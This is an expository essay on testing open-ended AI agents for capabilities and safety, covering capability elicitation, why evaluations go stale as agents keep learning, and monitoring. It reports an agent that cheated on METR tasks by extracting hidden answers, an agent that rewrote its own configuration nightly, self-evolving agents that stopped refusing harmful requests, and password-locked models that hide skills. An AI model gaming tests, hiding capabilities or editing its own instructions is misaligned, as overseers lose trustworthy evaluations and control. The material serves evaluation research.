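In one test of DeepMind's XLand agent, a purple pyramid stood on a raised floor with no ramp, a layout the world generator could not produce in training. The agent circled the raised floor and began throwing objects around. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end on the raised floor. The agent froze the slab in place with a gadget, walked up it and reached the pyramid. Stooke and colleagues present this as tool use, but also suggest that throwing things may simply be what the agent does when it is stuck. The agent never scored on another of their hand-written tests that required using objects to reach a higher floor.

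A capability is something an agent can do reliably, so a single success shows only that the behaviour is possible. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) offer informal definitions for language models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model *exhibits* a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For a translation task, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary is not. If a suitable prompt exists but the developer doesn't know it, the capability is *hidden* from that developer. For an agent in a simulated world, the equivalent of a prompt might be a level or a starting position that brings out the skill.

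Under these definitions, it is much easier to show that a model has a capability than to show that it lacks it. One good prompt is enough to show that the model has it, but after any number of failures there might still be a better prompt.

Researchers sometimes notice capabilities that nobody planned, as when OpenAI's researchers saw hide-and-seek agents ride on boxes. A company could also deliberately train a skill into a model and conceal it from an auditor. Whether the people responsible have noticed a capability matters most for safety, but someone who planned it at least knows what to test for.

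Developers who train an agent on fixed tasks can start looking for its capabilities from the list of those tasks. Developers who use an environment generator can start from a log of the tasks it produced, but the log can miss capabilities. XLand's agent, for example, could play hide and seek without having practised it. Training on fixed tasks has the same problem to a lesser degree, because a list of training tasks never shows everything an agent has learned from them.

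### Tests that people write

Stooke and colleagues built a test set of 11,746 tasks by combining 1,678 world-game pairs with seven different co-players. The worlds came from different stages of an evolving generator, so they ranged from simple to complicated. The games were spread evenly from cooperative to competitive. Each goal had at most three alternatives, with at most three conditions in each, so that people could understand the games quickly. This limit also excluded any skill that only a more complicated game would require.

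It was still hard to tell what each generated task measured, so the team wrote another 42 tasks by hand. The agent scored at least once in 36 of them, which is a lenient standard. In one task, it earned its reward by staying where it started. In another, it had to keep a sphere off the floor at the bottom of a slope without holding the sphere. An agent from an earlier generation repeatedly lifted and dropped the sphere, earning reward while it fell. The final agent also scored, but often by pinning the sphere against a wall with its body, which is a very different skill.

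Training produced some behaviours that it did not target, and researchers discovered them only by designing experiments that could reveal them. Goals never changed during a training episode, but when researchers switched the goal partway through each of 500 simple tasks, the agent did almost as well as when it started afresh. In another experiment, the agent could use either of two spheres, one of which the other player needed. Later versions of the agent avoided this conflict more often, although doing so did not necessarily earn them more reward.

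Baker and colleagues expected that watching games would become impractical as environments grew, so they wrote five tests of abilities they thought hide-and-seek agents might learn. In the first, six boxes each moved left or right behind a wall, and the agent had to report how many had gone each way. In the second, the agent had to lock a box and return to its starting point. In the third, it had to lock four boxes in an order it had to discover. The fourth required placing boxes on marked sites, and the fifth required building a shelter around a cylinder. The researchers gave the agents some further training on each test and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents that had previously earned rewards for exploring.

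The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three of the tests. Hiders routinely built shelters in their own game, but on the shelter construction test the hide-and-seek agents learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch and reached the same final reward. Baker and colleagues believe that the agents' skills were entangled and therefore hard to reuse. The procedure also reset the last layer of each network before further training, which may have erased part of the skill. An auditor who saw only these results could easily have concluded that the agents were not especially good at building shelters.

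### Searching for revealing situations

A program can search for informative tests much as POET searches for obstacle courses. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) used quality-diversity search to examine TiZero, an AI that plays simulated eleven-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a curriculum that people designed and beaten earlier systems by a wide margin.

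Their method, MADRID, divides the pitch into 160 cells according to the position of the ball. It also uses 51 reference players for comparison: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots that come with the game. For each combination of cell and reference player, it stores the most revealing starting position found so far. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a stored position and moves the players and the ball slightly at random.
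2. The reference player takes over one team against TiZero for 128 time steps. A goal for the reference player counts as 1, a goal against it as −1, and no goal as 0.
3. TiZero plays against itself from the same position, with the same scoring.
4. The estimated regret is the reference player's result minus TiZero's own, averaged over four repetitions. If this is higher than the regret of the position stored in that cell, the new position replaces it.

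In random starting positions, the average regret was slightly below zero, so TiZero looked stronger than the reference players. In the positions that MADRID found, the reference players scored against TiZero about 70% of the time. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted, and three defenders failed to stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball.

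MADRID can only find mistakes that at least one reference player avoids. If all 51 had misunderstood the offside rule in the same way, the regret would have been zero. The search also sorts positions only by where the ball is, because people chose that feature. It looks for weaknesses rather than unplanned capabilities, but a developer could reverse the comparison and search for situations where the finished agent does far better than all its earlier versions. This might reveal recently acquired skills if they affect the score.

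*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* presents MADRID and then extends the approach to language models. The resulting method, *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), fills a grid with adversarial prompts, requests designed to make a model misbehave. As in MADRID, the program alters stored entries and keeps the most effective one in each cell. A single run can produce hundreds of prompts. But people choose the grid's features and categories in advance, so it has no cell for a kind of misbehaviour they left out. The method is also less likely than a targeted attack to find a prompt for one specific behaviour.

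### A model that invents the tests

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) let a language model decide what to test. One model, the "scientist", proposes tasks for another, the "subject". The two can be copies of the same model.

The process starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist sees a random sample of earlier tasks and writes a new kind of task as a computer program, with instructions and a way to score the answer. Tasks with a single correct answer get an automatic check, and a language model judges the rest. The scientist adjusts the difficulty based on how easily the subject solves the task, and discards the task if it is too similar to those in the archive. Otherwise, the subject attempts it several times, and the program records a capability if the subject consistently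 succeeds or a failure if the subject consistently fails.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at a cost of about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online. It also failed some very simple tasks. When told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize them and replace "dog" with "cat", it did not replace "dog". In a survey, people judged 92.2% of the tasks to be clear and valid. Their judgments of the answers mostly agreed with the automatic scores, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lower on tasks that people found very difficult, and the automatic scores were slightly too high.

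This weakness matters because surprising capabilities are likely to appear in difficult tasks. One of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight is doubtful. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object given three views of it. The front view appears to show a four-unit square below a three-unit triangle, for a total height of seven, but the side view gives a height of five. GPT-4o described a pyramid with a height of three and a total height of five, and did not explain the discrepancy.

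Runs with different random seeds gave consistent collections of tasks, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that the method can produce a stable profile of a model. But a stable profile may be incomplete. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, with GPT-4o still the subject, the search produced 2,873 new tasks, many of them more abstract and unusual. GPT-4o had therefore missed many possible tests as the scientist, and repeating its search would probably have missed them again. After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of GPT-4o's own proposals still counted as new.

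Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists, and using the method to supplement existing safety tests. Their experiments covered only single exchanges of text. An agent that writes code over several days, or moves through a simulated world, could have abilities that no single exchange reveals.

### A little more training

An agent may fail a test because it lacks a skill, or because nothing in the test leads it to use the skill. A short period of further training can help distinguish these cases. In one of XLand's hand-written tasks, another player followed the agent, and the agent earned reward by leading that player onto a particular floor. The agent never succeeded, and Stooke and colleagues concluded that it lacked the understanding of other minds needed to manipulate the other player's movements. After about 30 minutes of training on this task, the agent succeeded consistently.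 Agents trained from scratch for the same time failed at most of the tasks in this experiment.

In those 30 minutes, the agent may have learned a simple routine, such as walking to the floor and waiting, without understanding the other player any better. But anyone who had concluded from the first result that the agent could not manipulate other players would soon have been wrong.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested the method on skills they knew the models had. They trained language models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Then they tried to recover the hidden skills without the password. On tasks requiring long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example was often enough to restore most of the performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also restored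 hidden skills on other kinds, including some locked with different passwords.

That last result is encouraging, because it suggests that training on a familiar skill might also bring out one nobody thought of. But Greenblatt and colleagues had hidden the skills artificially, and skills from an open-ended search may be separated in other ways. The examples also have to be good, since performance with poor ones remained lower no matter how many there were. Reinforcement learning can often make up for poor examples if testers can recognize a good answer, even if they cannot write one. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the method may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people providing the examples. This problem is especially likely with a skill no person has ever had.

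Further training can also create the skill it is supposed to reveal. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions that distinguish training that brings out an existing ability from training that teaches a new one, and supports them with proofs and toy models. The distinction hardly matters for some safety decisions. If anyone with access to an agent could give it a dangerous skill in half an hour, its developers need to know, whether or not the skill was already there.

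### Reading the network

Developers can also look for signs of a capability inside the agent's network. Stooke and colleagues recorded their agent's internal activity at 180,000 moments and trained a Kohonen network on it, producing a map that places similar patterns of activity close together. They then coloured the map by properties such as whether the agent was holding an object. If they could correctly guess a property from the colours at least 80% of the time, they counted it as represented.

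The map showed that the agent represented whether its goal was currently satisfied. It never received its reward as an input, so it must have worked this out from what it saw. The researchers found no sign that it tracked every condition in its goal, including those in alternatives it was not pursuing. The program drew the map without labels, but people chose which properties to look for, so a cluster corresponding to an unfamiliar skill could appear without anyone knowing what it meant.

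Recent studies of language models face the same difficulty. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to identify which of eight kinds of capability a user's request called for. On requests designed to mislead them, the probes were right only about 58% to 62% of the time. All eight kinds appeared in the probes' training data, so the results do not show that a probe could recognize a kind it had not been trained on. The study also did not test whether the models used this information when they acted. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) tries to avoid predefined categories by deriving skills from the model's own representations, though somebody still has to interpret the skills it finds. It applies this method to long mathematical solutions, where hand-written labels probably don't match how a model organizes its knowledge,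 and to safety training data.

These methods assume that researchers know how the network is built. For example, the researchers who found where a maze-solving network represented the cheese knew that its channels were laid out like maps of the maze, so they could look for a channel that was active at the cheese's location. If a search had also invented the architecture, they would first have had to work out what its parts were, which of them stored information and how they changed during learning. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this to neuroscientists' still unfinished effort to reverse-engineer the brain, which evolution produced. They also point out that existing methods often need manual analysis and suit only particular architectures, so even a moderately complex new design could take an enormous amount of work to understand.

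In 2020, they therefore called for methods that could interpret unfamiliar architectures automatically. As a more immediate step, they suggested trying existing methods on agents from current open-ended searches. By 2026, programs could invent and score thousands of tests, and researchers had found goals and plans inside several networks. But people had designed the architectures of those networks, so this work does not show that anyone could interpret an invented one. Because people chose its architecture, an agent like XLand's is no harder to interpret than one trained on fixed tasks. An agent produced by a complete AI-generating algorithm could pose a different kind of problem, because nobody would start with a description of its parts.

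### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that developers give an agent 300 tests for a dangerous ability and it fails them all. If its true success rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If an agent fails all of about 300 tests for a capability, the developers can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is at most about 1%. But an agent with a 1% success rate would succeed about 10,000 times in a million attempts. For large numbers of tests without a success, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in a million would take about three million such tests.

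The limit applies to one ability at a time. Suppose an agent has 100 abilities that each show up in 1% of tests. With 300 tests for each ability, developers should expect to miss about five.

Related tests also provide less information than the same number of independent tests. If the agent had failed all 11,746 tasks in XLand's test set, the formula would give a limit of about 255 successes per million. But each pair of world and game appeared seven times, with different co-players. If the outcome depended only on the world and the game, there would be only 1,678 independent tests, and the limit would rise to about 1,800 per million.

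The calculation also requires the tests to come from the same distribution as the situations in which people will use the agent. Suppose an ability appears only in a kind of situation that makes up 5% of real use and none of the tests. The agent could complete all 300 tests without showing the ability, yet show it 50,000 times in a million real uses. TiZero is a real example of this problem, since random positions gave almost no hint of the mistakes that MADRID found. A search like MADRID's may be much better at finding rare events, but it does not sample at random, so the formula can't be used to estimate what it missed.

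Even with a perfect sample, the limit applies only to the agent's behavior under test conditions. The XLand agent's success rate at leading the other player was zero, but it rose after half an hour of training.

All of this applies equally to agents trained on fixed tasks, but their developers may find it easier to choose a representative sample if they expect the agents to be used for much the same tasks.

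### Does someone have to imagine the capability first?

Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system's constant novelty makes its failures hard to list in advance. This is a serious problem for hand-written tests. Baker and colleagues, for example, did not test for box surfing, and it is hard to see how they could have, since it took them by surprise.

Other methods require less foresight. Samvelyan and colleagues only had to decide that goals mattered, choose a way of sorting positions, and find other players for comparison. They did not have to think of offside passes or own goals. Lu and colleagues had a model choose even the subject, which limited the tests to those the model could generate. Developers may therefore not need to imagine a capability in advance, but they do need to measure something it affects and recognize the capability when it appears. Baker and colleagues recorded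 how far boxes moved during each game, and the figure rose slightly when seekers learned to surf, but nobody could have identified the surfing from that figure without watching the games.

It may be more practical to list harmful outcomes than the abilities that could lead to them. In hide-and-seek, an alarm that went off whenever a seeker entered a locked shelter would have detected both ramp use and box surfing, without anyone having to foresee either. Similarly, testing whether an agent can get out of its sandbox doesn't require a list of escape routes. Testing for listed outcomes will still miss harms that nobody thought to list. An agent that could escape but had no reason to try would also pass the sandbox test.

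## Why safety evaluations go out of date during training

A test of a finished agent can miss an ability, but the agent stays the same while people look for it. If training continues, Monday's test results may no longer apply to the agent on Friday. Open-ended training never produces a final agent, so developers cannot wait to test one.

### A certificate that expires

Sheth and colleagues express the problem formally. Let h(A) be the harm that an artifact A would cause, and let M_t be what an observer knows at time t. The observer's estimate of the risk is

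R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t],

and the observer accepts A as safe if this is no higher than a threshold ε. A safety certificate fails over time if there are moments t < t′ < t* such that

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε.

Suppose the limit on acceptable risk, ε, is 0.01. An assessor puts the risk from next week's agent at 0.002 and the risk from next year's at 0.03. The assessor can justify a certificate that lasts a week but not one that lasts a year.

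An open-ended system can meet this condition, but open-endedness doesn't guarantee it. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge the same about a parallel condition, which replaces harm with a measure of how far an artifact departs from human values. The definitions of novelty and learnability don't mention harm or human values, so those two properties alone imply neither condition.

A frozen language model, which no longer learns, also meets the condition if its tenth answer is harmless and its thousandth is dangerous. But each test of a frozen model adds evidence about the same model, while test results for a learning agent become less informative as the agent changes from the version that was tested.

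Both estimates in the formula use what the observer knew at time t, so the formula covers only dangers that the observer can already foresee. An unforeseen danger would be worse, because an observer who expected next year's agent to be safe would not have known to put an expiry date on the certificate, and would discover the danger only when it arrived.

### More tasks than auditors

If an environment generator makes 1,000 tasks a day and a safety team can audit 200 of them, the backlog of unaudited tasks grows by 800 a day and reaches 292,000 after a year. The same team could audit a fixed list of 10,000 tasks in 50 days.

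Whether auditing 20% of the tasks is enough depends on what the team wants to know. If it audits 200 of that day's 1,000 tasks at random and finds no problem, it can be 95% confident that at most 13 of the 1,000 would have shown one. The precision of this kind of estimate depends much more on the number of audits than on the share of tasks they cover. But if just one task teaches the agent something dangerous, the team has an 80% chance of missing it.

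Combinations of tasks are much harder to cover. Ten thousand tasks form about 50 million pairs, and auditing them all at 200 a day would take more than 680 years. Pairs matter because an agent may carry something from one task into another. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that wrote a tool to find personal details, such as names and phone numbers, in customer data. The agent later reused the tool on medical data and missed ages and postal codes that could reveal who the patients were. An audit of the first task alone could easily have passed the tool.

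Developers who train on a fixed list of 10,000 tasks cannot check every combination either, because the list has just as many pairs. They can finish checking the individual tasks, which is impossible when a generator never stops producing new ones. In practice this is often a difference of degree, because some fixed collections, such as AdA's, are also too large to audit.

### Agents that change after the test

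Auditing every task would still not be enough if the agent changed after the audit. Shao and colleagues studied this in language-model agents that improve themselves, and called the harmful changes "misevolution". They looked at four things such an agent can change: its underlying model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it carries out the steps of a task).

To study changes to the model, Shao and colleagues tested systems including Absolute-Zero, in which one language model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them. Every model trained on data it had generated itself gave less safe answers afterwards. In two longer runs of 200 training steps, they measured safety every ten steps and saw it decline gradually, even though the self-generated data contained nothing openly harmful. Another agent, SEAgent, learned to operate a computer through a curriculum based on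 its own recent failures. Before this training it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, and afterwards it did neither.

An agent's behaviour can also change while the model stays fixed. Shao and colleagues had SE-Agent, a coding agent, work on SWE-bench problems for three rounds and summarize the strategies that had worked. They then asked it for harmful code with those summaries in its context. In another experiment, a program called AFlow searched for a better way to organize an agent's work on ordinary coding problems over 20 iterations. The best workflow wrote three independent answers and combined them. The combining step could make this innocuous-looking workflow less safe, because it could favour the more detailed answer, which could be the more dangerous one when the request was harmful.

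The memory and workflow experiments used the same set of requests for harmful code, with these results:

| Response to the requests | Before | After | After, with a cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: agent refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

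The cautionary prompt for the memory agent told it to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions. The prompt for the workflow told the combining step to pay attention to safety. Neither prompt restored the original level of safety. A short round of safety training for one of the Absolute-Zero models also fell short, raising its rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. The safety result from round 50 was therefore out of date within ten rounds.

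In a related test, seven models handled 40 cases with hand-written memories of past successes and failures. On average, they acted against the interests of users or other affected people in 71.8% of cases, but they never did so without the memories. In one case, a medical agent reassured someone who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

The experiments on tools are weaker evidence of change over time. They show that agents wrote and accepted insecure code, but not that the agents got worse, because there was no earlier, safer version for comparison. In each of 25 tests, an agent did a harmless task, during which it could write a tool, and then a similar task that contained a possible security trap. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the attempts were unsafe, either because the tool was faulty or because the agent used it carelessly. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the attempts and was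 also the tested model with the lowest unsafe rate. In another experiment, agents examined 371 samples made by inserting malicious code into software projects. The best model refused only 7.28% of them, but 69.0% when prompted to check for safety.

Only some of these systems generated their own tasks. SE-Agent and AFlow worked on fixed benchmarks that people had written, and both became less safe, so continued adaptation is enough to make a safety test go out of date even without an environment generator. The Absolute-Zero results come closer to open-ended training, but Shao and colleagues compared each model with its earlier self, not with a copy trained for just as long on tasks that people chose. It is therefore unclear how much of the decline came from the model inventing its own tasks.

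A walker in POET has no habit of refusing harmful requests, so these percentages can't be used to predict how such agents would change. But they can probably still lose a good habit when training stops rewarding it. If a generator stopped making levels with fragile objects, for example, nothing would maintain an agent's habit of avoiding them. The predator robots that evolved against prey lost their ability to avoid walls in much this way. The findings apply more directly to agents like SIMA 2, which start from a language model and learn from tasks that another model proposes. Brown and Young's maze experiments showed that goals can also persist from earlier training, so an agent may lose a safeguard and still pursue an old goal.

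Similar changes have already occurred outside the laboratory. Sheth and colleagues mention a report that the agent program OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later. Any test run before the job first changed the file was of an agent with different instructions.

### Failures that are hard to trace

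When an agent fails a test it passed earlier, its developers need to find the cause. If they do, they may be able to undo one change and keep most of their earlier results. Otherwise, they have to treat every older result as doubtful.

The customer-service agent was an easy case because the problem could be traced to one refund in a short log. In the Absolute-Zero runs, safety declined gradually, and no single incident explained the decline. Open-ended searches can also be very long. Sheth and colleagues note that FunSearch, a program that uses a language model to search for new algorithms, needed about a million iterations to find a useful method for packing items into bins.

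They also argue that open-ended systems undermine a standard way of finding causes, which is to change one thing and compare the results. In a long run, one early change affects which tasks come next, those tasks change the agent, and the changed agent affects later tasks. Two runs that began with a single difference may soon differ in thousands of ways. Runs are also hard to repeat exactly, for the reasons that arose with forked runs, such as commercial models giving different answers to the same request.

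Saved checkpoints partly remedy this problem by letting developers find when an agent began to fail a test. Suppose an agent passed a test on Monday, failed it on Friday and worked on 4,000 tasks in between. If the developers saved a copy after every task, they could test the middle copy, rule out the half of the run that cannot contain the change, and repeat the process on the other half. They would need about 12 tests to find when the agent began to fail, provided the test is reliable and the agent keeps failing once it starts.

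The cause may lie much earlier than that moment, as it did for citrate use in Lenski's bacteria. Ordinary training differs only in degree, since it also has slow declines and delayed causes, and its runs are hard to repeat exactly. But with a fixed list of tasks, developers can at least remove one task and rerun the training with the rest unchanged, whereas with a generator, removing a task can change all the later ones.

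### The moving yardstick

Safety tests that change along with the agent can keep up with it, but their scores from different dates are not comparable. Suppose an agent passes 90% of the tests in January and 90% of an automatically updated set in June. It may have become safer while the tests got harder, or less safe while they got easier.

Researchers who evolve competing populations have dealt with this problem for decades. They call it the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Each population's success depends on the other, which is also changing. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) points out that steady scores can therefore mean that neither population is improving or that both are improving at the same rate. Populations can also cycle, and *Governing Strategic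 Dynamics* (2025) describes how their gains may come and go instead of accumulating.

A run of wins can look like steady progress when there is none, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose the first generation's champion plays rock, the second plays paper, the third plays scissors and the fourth plays rock again. Each champion beats the one before it, but the fourth is no better than the first and would lose to the second.

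In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed to remedy this by saving old opponents and replaying them. At the end of a run, the best individual from each generation plays the best opponent from every earlier generation, and the researchers plot the results in a grid. Later individuals beat opponents from all earlier generations if the populations have made real progress, but beat some and lose to others if the populations have been cycling through the same strategies.

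Developers can use the same method for safety tests if they save both the tests and the agents. Running June's agent on January's tests shows whether it has lost a safeguard, and running January's agent on June's tests shows whether an apparently new failure already existed. If the June agent passes 95% of the old tests and the January agent passes only 60% of the new ones, the tests have become harder and the agent has become safer. Running every version against every test takes a lot of computation, since 50 saved agents and 50 sets of tests require 2,500 evaluations.

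An agent might beat every old opponent from its own past and still do badly against a new one. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* therefore also describes tests against opponents that evolved in separate runs. The equivalent for safety would be a set of tests that developed alongside a different agent. Both kinds of test have to stay out of training, or training may produce agents that behave well only on the test, as Charles Ofria's digital organisms did.

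This problem occurs whenever tests adapt to the agent. Ordinary training usually avoids it by keeping the same tests, at least until the agent passes nearly all of them.

### METR's measurements

Ordinary AI models have now reached that point on some tests. The evaluator METR estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. The estimates for existing models changed even though the models had not, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs.

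By March the new set was also becoming too easy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) also found that the results increasingly depended on choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake in the statistical model lowered the estimates for recent AI models by up to 20%, but affected those for older models less.

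A more capable model may also find ways around a test. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and counted such attempts.

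METR responded in November with harder tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used them to evaluate public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, making a set's longest tasks four times as long keeps it useful for only about seven extra months. The new set is also limited because most of its human completion times are estimates and it has few tasks that depend on judgment, which are the hardest to score.

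The measurements are still useful for following a trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed them, allowing for more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The individual time horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a safety decision about one model, its own time horizon may matter more than the trend.

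METR's experience shows that tests can go out of date without open-ended training. People chose its tasks, and it measures models one release at a time. The problem is therefore general to AI, but METR can give new tasks to an old, unchanged model. With an agent that never stops learning, this is possible only if its developers have saved an old version.

### Testing continuously

Sheth and colleagues recommend evaluating open-ended systems throughout their operation, with tests that adapt as the systems gain new abilities. How well this works depends on whether the agent changes gradually or suddenly. A gradual decline like Absolute-Zero's shows up as a trend, so developers can act before safety falls too far. A sudden change like the customer-service agent's gives no such warning. If developers test every ten rounds, such a change will go unnoticed for about five rounds on average, even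 if the test always detects it.

A short test may not detect unsafe behavior. An agent that behaves unsafely in 20% of situations has about an 11% chance of passing ten independent tests in a row. Testing after events that are likely to change the agent, such as an unusually high rating or a new tool, may be more efficient than testing on a fixed schedule.

Continuous testing also needs people and computing power. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR has limited capacity, so it measures some models a while after their release and may skip others. An outside evaluator that cannot test every release promptly would have little chance of keeping up with an agent that changes every hour.

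### Evaluators that learn

Automated evaluators could provide some of that capacity. Sheth and colleagues suggest using monitors that need little compute to check every output and pass suspicious cases to more capable monitors. They also suggest evaluators that learn alongside the agent and might themselves be open-ended.

Monitors would help with coverage, but human auditors should also check tasks the monitors don't flag. Suppose the team with 200 audits a day uses 150 on flagged tasks and 50 on a random sample of the other 850. If the random sample is clean, the team can be 95% confident only that no more than about 50 of those 850 tasks have a problem. If it audited only flagged tasks, it could not estimate how many problems the monitors were missing.

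Like the agent, an evaluator that learns keeps changing after people check it, so the results of that check become less informative over time. It could also forget how to detect old failures while it learns to detect new ones, as competing populations forget how to beat old opponents. Saved tests with known answers would help to reveal this forgetting, but not a blind spot that the evaluator shares with the people who wrote the tests.

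METR's November results show that models could not yet write such tests unaided. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving quickly. Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs were "borderline above the bar" by METR's standard, whereas a year earlier every model's designs had been clearly below it. Evaluators may soon be able to produce useful tests, but someone will still have to judge whether the tests measure the right thing.

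### Pausing training

Developers could also pause training at regular checkpoints and continue only if the agent passes its tests. The agent then stays the same during testing, and each pause leaves a saved version for later comparisons. But pausing doesn't reduce the number of untested task combinations, and the test results start going out of date as soon as training resumes.

Developers may not need to pause training to test an agent that trains only inside a secure simulator. They can save a copy and test it while training continues, as long as they release only the copy they tested. If the copy fails, they lose the computation spent since they saved it, but nobody outside the simulator has used the faulty agent.

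When an agent learns while serving customers, every new version goes straight into use. Even while developers test a copy, the live agent can keep changing as it learns from new mistakes. Developers could instead keep the tested version in service with its memory and weights frozen, and train a separate copy on the new experience. The copy would replace the live agent only after passing its tests. Customers would wait longer for improvements, and in a rapidly changing environment the live agent might make mistakes that the newer copy had already learned to avoid.

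## Whether safety constraints defeat the purpose of open-ended search

Testing a copy before it goes into service controls what leaves a training run. Developers could also restrict the run itself, by making the search discard candidates that look dangerous. The argument that this would defeat the purpose of the search has four steps:

1. The valuable results of an open-ended search depend on stepping stones.
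2. Nobody can reliably recognize those stepping stones when they first appear.
3. Safety constraints remove some candidates, so they will remove some stepping stones.
4. Constraints therefore cost the search the results that were the reason for running it.

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension between creativity and control with two imaginary societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share all their findings. In the other, a central agency controls what they work on and what they may tell each other. Ecoffet and colleagues think this control would greatly slow progress, but that the free society might also discover and spread better ways to make biological or nuclear weapons. In their view, the existing evidence doesn't show whether creativity and control can be reconciled.

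### Mazes with misleading dead ends

Much of the evidence for the first two steps comes from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who developed novelty search and later made the general case in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that a score for closeness to a goal becomes less informative as the goal becomes more ambitious, because the stepping stones to it may score badly.

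They tested this by evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. One search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal. Novelty search ignored the goal and rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new. It scored each final position x by its average distance from the k nearest positions that other robots had reached:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k,

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest position among the current robots and an archive of earlier discoveries.

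In the harder of two mazes, the goal-directed search kept getting stuck in dead ends near the goal and succeeded in 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search succeeded in 39. Selecting robots at random worked about as well as aiming for the goal, with 4 successes. In the easier maze, novelty search and the goal-directed search both succeeded every time, but novelty search needed about a third as many attempts.

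The comparison depends partly on the researchers' choice to score robots by straight-line distance, which rewards a dead end on the wrong side of a wall. A score based on the remaining distance along the corridors would have avoided this problem, so the experiment may show the danger of a bad measure rather than of having a goal. Stanley and Lehman could reply that calculating the better score requires already knowing the route, and that nobody knows the route to an ambitious goal.

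Novelty search also benefited from the researchers' choice to measure novelty by final position. When they instead measured it by distance from the goal, the search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs.

### The skull nobody was looking for

On the website Picbreeder, users pick appealing images from a small set, and the program produces mutated versions of them. Users can publish their results for others to develop further, and the site as a whole has no goal. One lineage led to a convincing image of a skull after 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

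In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) took six pictures that Picbreeder users had bred and made each one a target for the same evolutionary algorithm. A program, instead of users, selected the images that most resembled the target. Woolley and Stanley ran the algorithm 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations per run, with 150 images per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15.

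| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The one successful run for the eye took 4,840 generations. Even the successful runs produced unwieldy networks. Those for the crescent averaged about 26 connections, compared with 7 in the original.

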